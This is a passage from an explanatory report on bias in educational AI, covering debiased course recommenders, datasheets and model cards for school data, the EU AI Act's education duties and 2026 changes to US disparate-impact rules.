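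Students were least willing to consider subjects they thought the other sex dominated. These averaged 0.23, compared with 0.36 for subjects they associated with their own sex. Few students openly endorsed stereotypes. Wang and colleagues suggest unconscious bias as an explanation, but note that someone without bias might avoid a field where they expect discrimination.

The experiment had serious flaws. About 82% of the students had already settled on a subject, so most were unlikely to accept any suggestion. In *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) also point out that the debiased version ignored how popular each subject was. Students may have disliked obscure suggestions, whatever these implied about gender.

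Krause and colleagues ran a corrected version with 762 German adults and a catalogue of 100 adult-education courses. Their debiasing method reduced the average difference between a course's rank for women and for men from 3.8 places to 1.4, with almost no loss of accuracy on past choices. Participants still rated the ordinary recommender higher on average, but only the women significantly preferred it. The men slightly preferred the debiased one, a difference that could be due to chance.

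The women's preference may have little to do with stereotypes. Women made up 74% of the people in the training data, so the ordinary recommender may have predicted their tastes better. The courses were also mostly in subjects such as yoga and languages, and choosing one matters much less than choosing a degree. Both studies measured what people thought of suggestions, and neither tracked what they went on to study.

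Explaining the problem did not clearly help. In a follow-up survey in *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), students thought explanations would make them more willing to accept debiased suggestions. But when Krause and colleagues gave half their participants a short explanation of gender bias, it made no significant difference to their ratings.

User feedback is therefore a weak safeguard. A company that tested both versions and kept the higher-rated one could end up with the stereotyped version, even if the raters were the women whom the stereotypes might hold back. A preference between two lists also can't show whether a student would have liked a course that was on neither. This doesn't mean that students' preferences are mistaken or that a college should override them.

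A college can investigate that by recording which courses the system shows, as well as which ones students take. For each course and group, it can then calculate what Krause and colleagues call the choice ratio:

choice ratio = times people chose the course / times they saw it

The training data came from people who repeatedly chose between four random courses, so no recommender had influenced what they saw. Women chose a class on baking a vegan Black Forest cherry cake 38% of the times they saw it, and men 9%. This is good evidence of a real difference in taste, at least among the people in the study.

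Harbour could do the same on a small scale by filling one place on every student's list with a random course the student is qualified to take. If women chose computing almost as often as men when they saw it, the low number of women in past classes would be partly due to the college recommending it to them less often. If they chose it much less often, the college would need to look for causes outside the recommender, such as how the course is taught or what students have heard about it.

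Developers can build such checks in from the start, since they already hold the records of which students saw which recommendations. *TeamUp* (2026), which matches students to projects and teammates, planned for this in its design and compared results across the demographic groups it had data for. Outsiders would need the same records, because final enrolments alone can't separate students' choices from the system's.

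## What should the documentation of an educational dataset or model contain?

Documentation should explain to outside readers whom the data describe, who is missing, how each label was assigned, how well a model works for each demographic group, and which uses to avoid. The two best-known formats are the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model. Both need extra fields for education, because a mark is hard to interpret without the rules used to assign it.

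### Datasheets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven parts. Here is one question from each, in plain words, with answers that Harbour College might give about its dropout data:

| Part | Question | Harbour's answer |
|---|---|---|
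| Motivation | Why did you make the dataset? | To choose which students advisers contact |
| Composition | Is it a sample, and does it represent everyone? | It omits students who left before week six and has only 40 deaf students |
| Collection | Did people agree to this use of their data? | They accepted a general privacy notice that did not mention prediction |
| Processing and labelling | What did you do to the raw records? | We labelled everyone who did not return as a dropout, including transfers |
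| Uses | What should nobody use it for? | Measuring effort by log-ins, because the counter misses phones |
| Distribution | Who else will get it? | The software vendor, without names |
| Maintenance | Who will correct and update it? | The registry, every October |

Gebru and colleagues want a dataset's makers to read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data, since some mistakes are hard to fix later. Harbour, for example, can't easily ask 10,000 former students for consent now. Gebru and colleagues also oppose filling in datasheets automatically, because the questions are meant to make people think about their work and change it if necessary.

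An early draft of the datasheet had a separate section on law and ethics. Gebru and colleagues tested the draft with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid that section, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. Harbour's datasheet would therefore record what the college told students, and a reader who knows the law could judge whether that was enough.

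The maintenance questions matter because links to datasets can stop working. In *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) checked the links to 13 education datasets listed in a 2020 survey and found that four no longer worked.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- or two-page document to accompany each released model. It gives the model's maker, version and date, its intended uses and users, and its out-of-scope uses. It then describes the test data, training data, performance measures and any cut-off, followed by results for each group, ethical considerations and remaining cautions.

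The card usefully includes one list of groups for which performance might differ and another of groups the developer tested, along with the reason for any mismatch. Harbour's card could list disability and first language as relevant, with a note that there is no separate result for deaf students because the test data included only about eight.

Mitchell and colleagues also ask for results on combinations of groups. Their example is a failed 1976 lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, even though the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men.

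The sample card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting", for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows how a card can prevent misuse. It states that the program is unsuitable for detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos judged only how faces looked. A school that wanted to measure pupils' enjoyment of lessons would learn that it needed a different tool. The card also gives error rates by age and gender, and notes that the test data did not record skin type.

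A second sample card covers software that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated groups more equally. A card for one version can therefore mislead users of another, so developers need to update the card with each release.

### Data statements and machine-readable formats

A data statement is a similar document for collections of text or speech. Bender and Friedman proposed the format in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), and later guides revised it, most recently the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024). Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major's 2021 version, *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, includes questions about which varieties of a language appear in the data, who the speakers or writers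 were, and who labelled the text.

For a collection of student essays, the labellers are the markers. An auditor would learn from a data statement which dialects the students used and what kind of people marked the essays. A table of essays and grades doesn't show either. Data statements could therefore help fill the gap that Baker and Hawn found in research on dialect.

Bender and colleagues suggest having someone outside the project interview the team, because an outsider will notice what the answers leave out. They also recommend publishing the data statement even when the data must stay private. A school could do this for its pupils' essays, as long as the statement identifies nobody.

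Croissant is a format for describing datasets that software can read. *Croissant* (2024) describes it as an extension of Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling information on websites. A Croissant file has four layers, which cover general facts about the dataset (such as its name and licence), the files it contains, the columns and data types in each table, and what the data means for machine learning (such as which column is the label). According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), this lets search engines find the dataset and common machine-learning programs load it directly.

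Croissant also has an extension for information about responsible use. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that writes Croissant files for datasets whose owners can't upload them, such as medical records. The tool includes the responsible-use fields only if a person supplies them. A program can work out that a column called "disability" contains only "Y" and "N", but not that many students chose not to declare one. Automation therefore saves time on file names and column types, but it does not replace the work that Gebru and colleagues want people to do.

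### What education needs beyond the general templates

*A Specification For CS Education Dataset Documentation* (Marwan, Bart and Price, 2025) gives an example of what general templates can miss. A researcher who sees in a dataset that few students completed a programming task might conclude that the students were struggling, when in fact the task was optional and earned extra credit.

One template for computing courses covers the classroom, the students, the assessments and the teaching materials. Those who fill it in record the number of instructors, students' earlier experience of computing, topics taught before data collection began, penalties for late work, the weight of each assessment and the marking rubric. They also include the problems students worked on, the help available to them and, if possible, the syllabus.

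This would have prevented the mistake about the optional task, but the template leaves out much that a bias audit needs. It asks for students' age, gender and race but not for disability, family income or first language. It asks which programming language students used but not which language their teachers spoke. It has no question about consent or opting out. Marwan and colleagues call the work preliminary, and an institution could add the missing fields:

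| Field | What to record | How it can affect a bias check |
|---|---|---|
| Course and curriculum | Topics taught, and which tasks were compulsory | A group may do worse on a topic because its school never taught it |
| Grading | Pass mark, rubric, late penalties, and whether markers saw names | An essay worth 60 may appear as 50 because the student handed it in late |
| Opt-outs | How many students refused, by group where safe | The remaining students may not represent a group that often refuses |
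| Age and consent | Ages at collection, who consented, and to what | A parent may have agreed to teaching use but not to research |
| Language | Language of teaching and of the test, separately from first language | Low marks in maths may reflect difficulty with the wording |

Documentation for data from learning apps should also include the rules that decide what each student sees. If an app stops setting fractions questions after three correct answers in a row, a pupil with only three recorded answers may have mastered the topic or may have given up. *A Tiered Framework for Educational Event Data Documentation* (Wei, Prado and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five documentation traditions and found that none gave guidance on recording such rules. It also found little guidance on data with several levels, such as attempts within problems, problems within sessions and pupils within classes.

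### A partial datasheet for OULAD

OULAD, the Open University dataset of distance learners, is a good example because its makers published much of what a datasheet needs. These answers draw on the paper and website by Kuzilek and colleagues:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does each of the 32,593 student records describe? | One student's registration for one run of one course, so a person who repeats a course can appear twice |
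| Whom does it cover? | Students on seven large distance-learning courses in 2013 and 2014 |
| Who is missing? | 5,646 students whom the anonymisation process removed; no breakdown by group |
| Which student characteristics are absent? | Ethnicity, first language and household income, among others |
| Which facts about teaching are absent? | Course titles and content, the tutor, and the student's study group |
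| What counts as a pass? | For one assessment, 40 out of 100. For a course, a final result of "Pass" or "Distinction" |
| Can a user recalculate the final result? | Usually not, because most final exam marks are missing |
| What did students agree to? | The university told applicants that researchers might use and share their data. They could not opt out |

Some of the missing facts about teaching were left out to protect privacy. The university replaced course names with codes, so a researcher can tell that a course was in social science but not what it taught.

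A datasheet should also explain how ordinary data preparation can change who is in a study. *ouladFormat R package* describes one science and technology course that began in October 2013 with 1,938 registered students, of whom 1,507 have assessment data. A study limited to students with assessment data would exclude 22% of those registered, including one who left eight days before teaching began. If early leavers come disproportionately from one group, the study will underestimate that group's dropout rate.

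Missing marks are another problem. One student on the course scored 27 on the first assignment and has no mark for the second, which carried slightly more weight. By default, the package counts a missing mark as zero, which gives this student an average of 12. Leaving out the second assignment gives an average of 27. Both methods are defensible, but a reader needs to know which one a study used.

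From these facts, a datasheet could warn against several uses:

- **Checking fairness by ethnicity, first language or household income.** The data do not record them.
- **Investigating whether tutors mark some groups harshly.** Tutors marked many of the assignments, but the dataset identifies neither the tutors nor the work.
- **Choosing a model for schools or campus universities without testing it there.** The students were distance learners at one university.
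- **Claiming to represent today's students.** The newest records are from 2014.
- **Treating February and October runs as interchangeable.** Kuzilek and colleagues warn that their structures may differ and recommend analysing them separately where possible.

### How one pass mark changes a conclusion

In a study that predicts "passes" in OULAD, "pass" could mean at least three things. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that 95.6% of submitted assessments scored at least 40, the official pass mark. *Utilizing grid search cross-validation with adaptive boosting for augmenting performance* reports course results of 9% distinction, 38% pass, 22% fail and 31% withdrawn. The course pass rate, including distinctions, is therefore much lower, at 47% of all registrations, or 68% without the students who withdrew.

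The three rates differ so much partly because students who submit nothing get no assessment score. They are left out of the 96% rate but count as failures or withdrawals in the 47% rate. A model that predicted a pass for every submitted assessment would be about 96% accurate but would not identify anyone who needed help.

The choice of mark also changed the gender gap in the audit of knowledge tracing. Across the models, ABROCA for gender was 0.032 to 0.039 with a mark of 40, 0.007 to 0.014 with a mark of 60, and 0.015 to 0.019 with a mark of 70.

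The models were not necessarily most biased at a mark of 40. Chance inflates ABROCA when one outcome is rare, and only about 4% of the results in the test data, roughly 1,100 among women and men combined, were failures at that mark. A reader can weigh bias against chance as an explanation only if the documentation gives the mark. If it says only that the model predicts "correct" answers, a reader might assume that a score of 55 counts as correct, although the main analysis used a mark of 70.

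### How to write a limitation

Here is a badly written limitation:

> The data may contain bias.

This is true of every dataset, so it can't help a school choose between two products or decide how to use one. Using the results for Eedi, the dataset of pupils' maths answers, the developer of a tutoring app based on the AKT model could write this instead:

> The model predicts answers less accurately for pupils eligible for free school meals or similar support. On test data from 1,702 eligible pupils and 5,085 others, its AUC was 0.023 lower for the eligible pupils. ABROCA was also 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.030), and none of 200 random shuffles of the group labels produced a gap as large. Eligibility is unknown for 71% of pupils in the dataset. The model's predictions should not be the only basis for deciding when a pupil can stop practising a skill. Teachers should review these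 decisions, starting with the skills with the largest gaps.

The second version specifies the group, the size of the gap, how the developer tested it and what the school should do. A school with many eligible pupils might pay for the extra teacher time or choose another product. It could also repeat the test on its own pupils, which it couldn't do with only the vague version.

Wei and colleagues' framework grades a dataset's documentation on 16 questions, using three levels. On the question about limitations, documentation reaches the lowest level if it gives only "generic caveats", the middle level if it describes specific known problems, and the highest if it reports measured bias or uncertainty. The highest level is a good target, but accepting generic caveats at all seems too lenient. Wei and colleagues have not yet tested whether the levels separate useful documentation from poor.

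Developers should describe inconclusive results just as precisely. The audit of OULAD found no significant gap for disabled students when the pass mark was 70, but the test data included only 327 of them, with about seven predictions each. It is more honest to write "We found no significant gap, but with 327 disabled students we could have missed a small one" than "The model is fair to disabled students".

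### When details could identify a student

Results for small groups can reveal private facts. If only one deaf student takes nursing at Harbour, a card that reports how many deaf nursing students the model flagged would reveal to classmates whether that student was flagged. Leaving out the nursing figure might not help, because anyone could work it out by subtraction if the card gave the number flagged among all 40 deaf students and among the 39 on other courses.

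The simplest solution is to combine several years of records, which protects individuals and makes the results more reliable. The college could also publish results only for larger groups and give the details to an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. Mitchell and colleagues mention differential privacy, which usually adds random noise to published figures so that readers can't tell whether any one person was in the data. With very small groups, though, enough noise to protect people could hide a real gap.

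Whichever method the college chooses, the documentation should list the groups that the college combined or left out. Otherwise readers may think nobody checked those groups, or that the check found no problem. OULAD's documentation could have included the percentage of disabled students before and after anonymisation, and the same comparison for each of the other characteristics. With thousands of records, these figures would have shown which groups lost the most students, while posing little risk to any individual.

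### When nobody knows where the data came from

Researchers often work with datasets that someone else made and may not have documented. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) offers a shorter template for experts describing such datasets. It omits questions about how the makers collected and processed the data, because the experts are unlikely to know the answers, but they can still add anything they do know.

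Bender and colleagues' advice to state explicitly what is unknown is better for bias audits. The shorter template is easier to complete, but if it has no question about consent, a reader may not realise that nobody knows whether students gave it. Writing "Consent: unknown" adds only two words and gives a school a reason to look for another dataset.

Documentation should also state where the labels came from. MM-TBA, the dataset that failed all four of Ma and Zhang's checks, contains lecture segments scored for teaching quality by a GPT language model rather than by students or trained observers. A model trained on these scores learns to reproduce GPT's ratings, including any prejudice about how lecturers speak. Documentation that calls this column "lecture quality" without naming its source would mislead almost every user.

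### When the model's training data are secret

Mitchell and colleagues ask developers for at least basic figures on the groups represented in the training data, even when the data are confidential, as they are for most commercial LLMs. Their card for the toxicity software gives no such figures, but it lists comments from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labelled by paid members of the public, among the training data.

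The same card shows how developers can test for bias without revealing their training data. Its developers tested the software on invented sentences, swapping in words for different identities, much like the counterfactual tests of tutors. They warn in the card that these sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

A school or its supplier could write a similar card for a tutor. It can't fill in the training data, but it can record:

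- the exact version of the model and the date of each test
- the instructions and student details that the software adds to each prompt
- the subjects, ages and languages covered by the tests
- the results of counterfactual tests for each group, with the number of prompts
- what the developer has disclosed about the training data, with "unknown" for the rest

A supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name, so the school should ask the supplier to announce such changes and should repeat the tests after each one.

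## Are documentation and auditing required, are they done, and do they help?

The European Union will require makers of many educational AI systems to document them and examine their data for bias, but not until 2 December 2027. The United States has no comparable federal duty, and in 2026 its Education Department dropped a rule that had let it act on unequal results without proof of intent. For now, most developers who document or audit their systems do so by choice, and many developers do neither. Datasheets seem to help engineers notice problems, but it is much harder to show that students are treated better as a result.

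### How much educational data can outsiders check?

Ma and Zhang could audit only datasets that they could download, and most research on students uses data that other researchers cannot get. Švábenský and colleagues examined all 1,125 papers that the three leading conferences in the field published from 2020 to 2024. They found that 204 of the papers, about 18%, used open datasets, and they counted 172 such datasets in total.

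That figure includes papers that reuse somebody else's dataset. An earlier study of one of these conferences found that 11 of 151 papers (7%) had published their own data. Open data also seem scarce in research on predicting how students will do. A review of 74 such papers mentions only three that used public datasets, and all three used OULAD, which doesn't record ethnicity or first language.

Privacy is only part of the reason data are not shared. Švábenský and colleagues cite a study in which researchers who asked each other for data got slow and often negative replies. The most common reasons for refusing were lack of time (29%) and data that were no longer available (28%), ahead of privacy and legal concerns (23%). In a separate survey of 7,719 researchers, 46% said they had trouble organising their data for others to use. Companies that make educational software hold much larger datasets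 but have a commercial reason to keep them private.

Public datasets can also be badly explained. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Hugging Face, a website where developers publish datasets and models. The most popular datasets there usually have a completed description, but the vast majority of datasets don't. The descriptions that exist contain far more information about the structure of the data than about social or ethical matters, and many leave the social and ethical fields blank. A college that found a dropout dataset described this way might learn the number of rows and the type of each column, but not which students were missing from the data.

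### Why people skip it

One explanation is that the forms don't suit the people who have to fill them in. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed 59 publications that proposed, extended or tested tools for documenting datasets. They found that the tools' creators rarely made the practical benefits of documentation clear, and tended to design general tools around their own needs instead of their users'. The creators also paid little attention to the work involved, and often put off considering how a tool would fit with existing systems and regulations.

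Even automated tools created work for individuals. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues want institutions to support documentation instead of leaving it to whoever prepares the data. At Harbour College, that might mean giving the registry paid hours to write the datasheet and making one manager responsible for it. Because the review covers what tool-makers wrote, it can suggest but not prove why people avoid these tools.

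In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company about data documentation. The practitioners included data scientists, engineers and project managers. Between two interviews, each practitioner answered every question in *Datasheets for Datasets* about a dataset they had recently used.

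The practitioners thought documentation was useful, especially for finding datasets and helping new colleagues understand them. But they usually improvised it, and they cared more about whether a dataset was approved for use than about what might go wrong if somebody used it. They had trouble imagining what a reader new to the data would need to know. When they couldn't answer a question, they typically didn't ask anyone else.

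More worryingly, the practitioners did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though the list includes questions about which demographic groups a dataset contains and whether people consented to the use of their data. Heger and colleagues recommend explaining how particular features of a dataset can cause harm, and adding more explicit prompts to think about it. For example, a form could follow "How many disabled students are in the data?" with "How large a difference in error rates could you detect with that number?"

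The practitioners also wanted as much automation as possible, which Gebru and colleagues had opposed. But some worked with data that arrive continuously, such as answers in a learning app, and were unsure what to treat as the dataset, which someone has to decide before a program can count anything in it.

A study of fourteen people at one company can't show how common these problems are, and it wasn't about schools. Heger and colleagues also say the exercise was not a fair trial of datasheets, because they gave people all the questions at once in a Word document, without the guidance on when to answer each one.

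### Noticing a problem and acting on it

The best-known experiment on whether datasheets work is Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd gave 23 participants a machine-learning problem and a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The eleven who also had a datasheet consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve.

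This result is encouraging because it suggests engineers will read a datasheet if they have one. But 23 people is a small sample, and it is easier to voice a concern in an experiment than in a job with a deadline. The participants also received a finished datasheet, whereas Heger and colleagues studied people who had to write one and found much less reflection. A datasheet can only help its readers if the writer noticed the problem or at least recorded the facts that reveal it.

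Documenting a problem does not ensure that anyone fixes it. Suppose an engineer at Harbour's software vendor reads in the datasheet that the log-in counter misses log-ins from phones. The engineer could remove the log-in feature, ask Harbour to fix the counter, or mention the problem in the model card and change nothing. Only the first two would help students who rely on phones, and both cost money. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners put scale and cost first when making decisions about data, so mentioning the problem and changing nothing may be the most common choice.

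Timing also matters because it is very hard to withdraw a dataset once other people have copies. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues give an example from medicine, in which researchers were still citing falsified trial data approvingly eleven years after its retraction. A warning added to OULAD today would not reach everyone who downloaded it years ago.

Audits have sometimes led to action. DUO's algorithm was suspended, Wisconsin's dropout scores were withdrawn and Google removed its behaviour-plan shortcut, all after outsiders published their findings. The publicity may have mattered as much as the statistics. But three well-known cases are weak evidence of how often organisations ignore audits, because an audit that changes nothing is less likely to make the news.

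### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems intended to:

- decide who gets into an institution, or assign people to one
- evaluate what students have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
- assess what level of education someone should receive or can get access to
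- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests

This wording clearly covers some of the systems that researchers have audited, but not all of them:

| System | Does the list cover it? |
|---|---|
| Software that scores applicants for admission | Yes |
| Automated essay marking | Yes |
| A maths app that uses past answers to choose the next exercise | Probably, because it evaluates learning in order to steer it |
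| Dropout prediction | Unclear, because it estimates whether students will stay and not what they have learned |
| An AI-writing detector used on coursework | Unclear, because the list mentions only tests |
| A tutor that explains but never assesses | Probably not |
| A general chatbot that a student asks for college advice | Probably not |

Regulators and courts may read the list differently. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as software that scores individual students usually does.

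The strictest duties may not apply to the chatbots students use most. This is a weakness, because the counsellor and tutor studies found some of the clearest signs of stereotyping.

#### Duties on data and documentation

The provider, usually the company that makes the system, must record where the data came from and what they are supposed to measure. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose, and they must reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A marking system trained only on German speakers' essays would need more data before a school with many Japanese speakers could rely on it.

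The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The act singles out systems whose outputs later become inputs, such as a recommender that learns from choices it influenced.

These duties match much of what researchers recommend, but the act doesn't say how many students from a group are enough or how large a gap is acceptable. If Harbour's vendor reported no significant bias against deaf students on the basis of eight test cases, a regulator would have to decide whether that counted as an examination.

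Before selling the system, the provider has to write technical documentation. The act names datasheets among the contents, and these must cover the origin, selection and labelling of the training data. The documentation must also include the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for, and the measures used to test for potentially discriminatory effects. Regulators can demand to see the documentation, but the act doesn't require the provider to publish it. Schools get instructions for use, which must include performance for particular groups "when appropriate".

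Providers of educational systems normally check their own compliance, with no outside auditor. This is cheaper and faster, but it means the company checking for bias is also the one with the most to lose from finding it. Schools have duties too. For example, public institutions must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

#### Permission to use sensitive data

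EU privacy law gives special protection to data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which makes it hard to check for bias related to them. As an exception, the AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations, record why they needed it and delete it afterwards.

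Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments passed in 2026 extend the legal basis for some of this processing. The change could make bias checks easier, but a provider still can't analyse students' ethnicity if their school never recorded it. The Dutch approach, in which the national statistics office returned only rounded counts for groups, may remain the better option where such an office exists. Checks on sex, family income and first language depend less on the exception because these aren't normally in the specially protected categories.

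#### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force. It moved the start for educational systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the act is expected to take full effect.

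Until then, a European school that buys marking software can't use the AI Act to demand a bias examination. But older laws still apply. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had no objective justification for its risk criteria, without needing the AI Act's high-risk rules.

### What changed in American law in 2026

American civil rights law bans discrimination by schools and colleges that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour and national origin, and other laws cover sex and disability. These laws apply when a school uses software, although they were not written for it.

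Since the 1970s, the Education Department's regulations under Title VI had also covered disparate impact, the unequal effects of a neutral rule. *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Nixon Peabody, explains that if a policy disproportionately affected students of one race, the institution had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative was available.

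This suited the problems that audits find in software. Suppose an American college used a model based on postcodes to decide who could take an advanced course, and the model excluded Black students far more often than others. Even if nobody had intended this, the department could have asked the college why it needed postcodes and whether a model without them would work as well.

On 24 July 2026 the department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. It will now act only on intentional discrimination and discriminatory harassment. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under these regulations, so students can't bring the Title VI disparate impact cases that the department no longer will.

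#### The arguments for and against the repeal

In its official notice, *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), the U.S. Department of Education argues that the old rule let demographic data alone prove that a school had broken the law. The department says this pushed schools into "racial balancing" and made them consider race when disciplining pupils. It also says the change fits the original meaning of the statute, avoids constitutional problems and lowers the cost of compliance.

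In a joint statement, sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the repeal and called on the department to restore the rule and enforce it robustly (National Center for Youth Law, *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule*, 2026). They said the repeal "has no basis in law or morality" (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told the Associated Press that districts may be more likely to keep harmful policies if they know the department won't investigate.

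If Nixon Peabody's account is right, a school could defend a policy by showing that it was necessary, so the claim that data alone could prove a violation is too strong. But the department's worry about incentives is reasonable, because a school that fears an investigation may find it easier to change its numbers than to justify its policy. The critics' prediction is also plausible, and it seems the more serious concern for software, because there may be no discriminatory intent to prove when a vendor's model picks up a proxy by itself.

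The department issued the rule without inviting public comments. Nixon Peabody expected court challenges on this point and advised colleges not to assume the matter was settled.

#### The withdrawn guidance on AI

On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Education withdrew 118 guidance documents, the oldest from 1979. One of them dealt with AI bias, according to *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026). *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs* (Knott, 2026) reports that the department called the documents "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary". Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote that the backlog of conflicting guidance burdened the public, and that the department would no longer rely on the documents as statements of its position.

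The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, first issued in November 2024, now carries a notice that the department has rescinded it. It gave examples of complaints that would probably justify an investigation, and several resemble the findings of audits:

- A teacher fails two English learners because an AI detector wrongly flags their essays, and the principal believes the detector.
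- Software trained on a school's racially biased discipline records gives Black students higher risk scores, which lead to harsher punishments.
- Dropout software that uses race flags many Black and Hispanic students, and an assistant principal leaves flagged students out of college visits.
- Scheduling software learns from past enrolments, in which boys took computer science twice as often as girls, and places only one girl in the class.

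The guidance had no legal force, by its own terms, so withdrawing it doesn't make any of these practices lawful. But complaints based on the examples would now differ in strength. In the dropout case, the software uses race directly and a staff member makes the decision, so a complaint of intentional discrimination is still realistic. In the discipline case, the software doesn't use race, and the principal tells parents that this makes it less biased than a person. That claim is wrong for the same reason that deleting a sensitive column doesn't remove bias, but the principal may sincerely believe it. This complaint would probably be harder to win now. The scheduling case rests on the law against sex discrimination, which the July rule did not change.

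Schools have lost a plain explanation of how old laws apply to new software. Modan (2026), in *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*, cites an expert who thinks the withdrawals will confuse schools.

#### Can an American school still audit by race?

A school can probably still investigate its own racial disparities, but it has reason to be careful. Another withdrawn document explained when Title VI permitted such investigations, and Modan reports that the department now considers it misleading. Ma (2026) writes in the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* that the administration regards examining different outcomes for different groups as itself a form of racial discrimination.

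Nixon Peabody notes that colleges must still keep compliance data and give them to the department on request, and that these data can be a college's best evidence that it applied neutral criteria consistently. The Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025, but according to the National Law Review, its rule still allows data on unequal outcomes to help prove intentional discrimination.

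Measuring a gap and repairing it are therefore best considered separately. Calculating a model's error rates for Black and White students doesn't change how the college treats anyone. Giving the two groups different cut-offs or adjusting their scores does, so these repairs are much riskier legally. Correcting a faulty log-in counter or paying bursaries on time would help whoever was affected without using race.

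#### State law

States can be stricter than the federal government. Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among those where institutions may still have duties concerning unequal effects. A few states have also passed laws on documentation. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe a Californian law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a general account of their training data when they release a model. A school could use this account to fill in part of an AI tutor's model card otherwise marked "unknown", though it is unlikely to include details such as how many of the writers were English learners.

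They also cite a Colorado law that requires documentation for high-risk systems. The state legislature postponed it in 2025, so a college there should check which duties are in force.

### What schools can demand without a law

A school has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. Even a school outside Europe can ask for the results for each group of students that the AI Act will eventually require, and refuse to buy a product without them. It can also ask to test the product on last year's students, since it already knows how they did. This test would show whether a model like the one trained on a single Portuguese school works any better than guessing the average grade.

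A school's contract with a supplier should give the school access to individual predictions, because it may not be possible to calculate error rates for each group from a dashboard of averages. The contract should also specify what happens if a later audit finds a problem. A datasheet alone doesn't give the supplier a reason to act on the finding, but having to correct the fault or refund the fee does.

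Most schools are too small to audit educational algorithms well by themselves. School districts or groups of colleges could buy together and pool their audit results, which would also make it harder for a supplier to refuse to answer their questions.

Certification is another way to share the work, because one organisation tests a product on behalf of many buyers. But a certificate's usefulness depends on the test, so a buyer needs to know which version of the product the certifier tested, on which students, and whether it compared groups of students or only read the company's policies.

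Some voluntary schemes exist outside education. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues mention Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, including the training data. They also describe licences that let a dataset's makers restrict how others use it, and a rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that researchers submitting papers must document their data and models.

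The conference rule is the easiest for education researchers to copy, since their own conferences already decide which papers to accept. But one study that Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite found that documentation quality in the NeurIPS datasets track varied widely. Requiring documentation gets people to submit it, but reviewers also have to read it and send it back if it says only that the data may contain bias.
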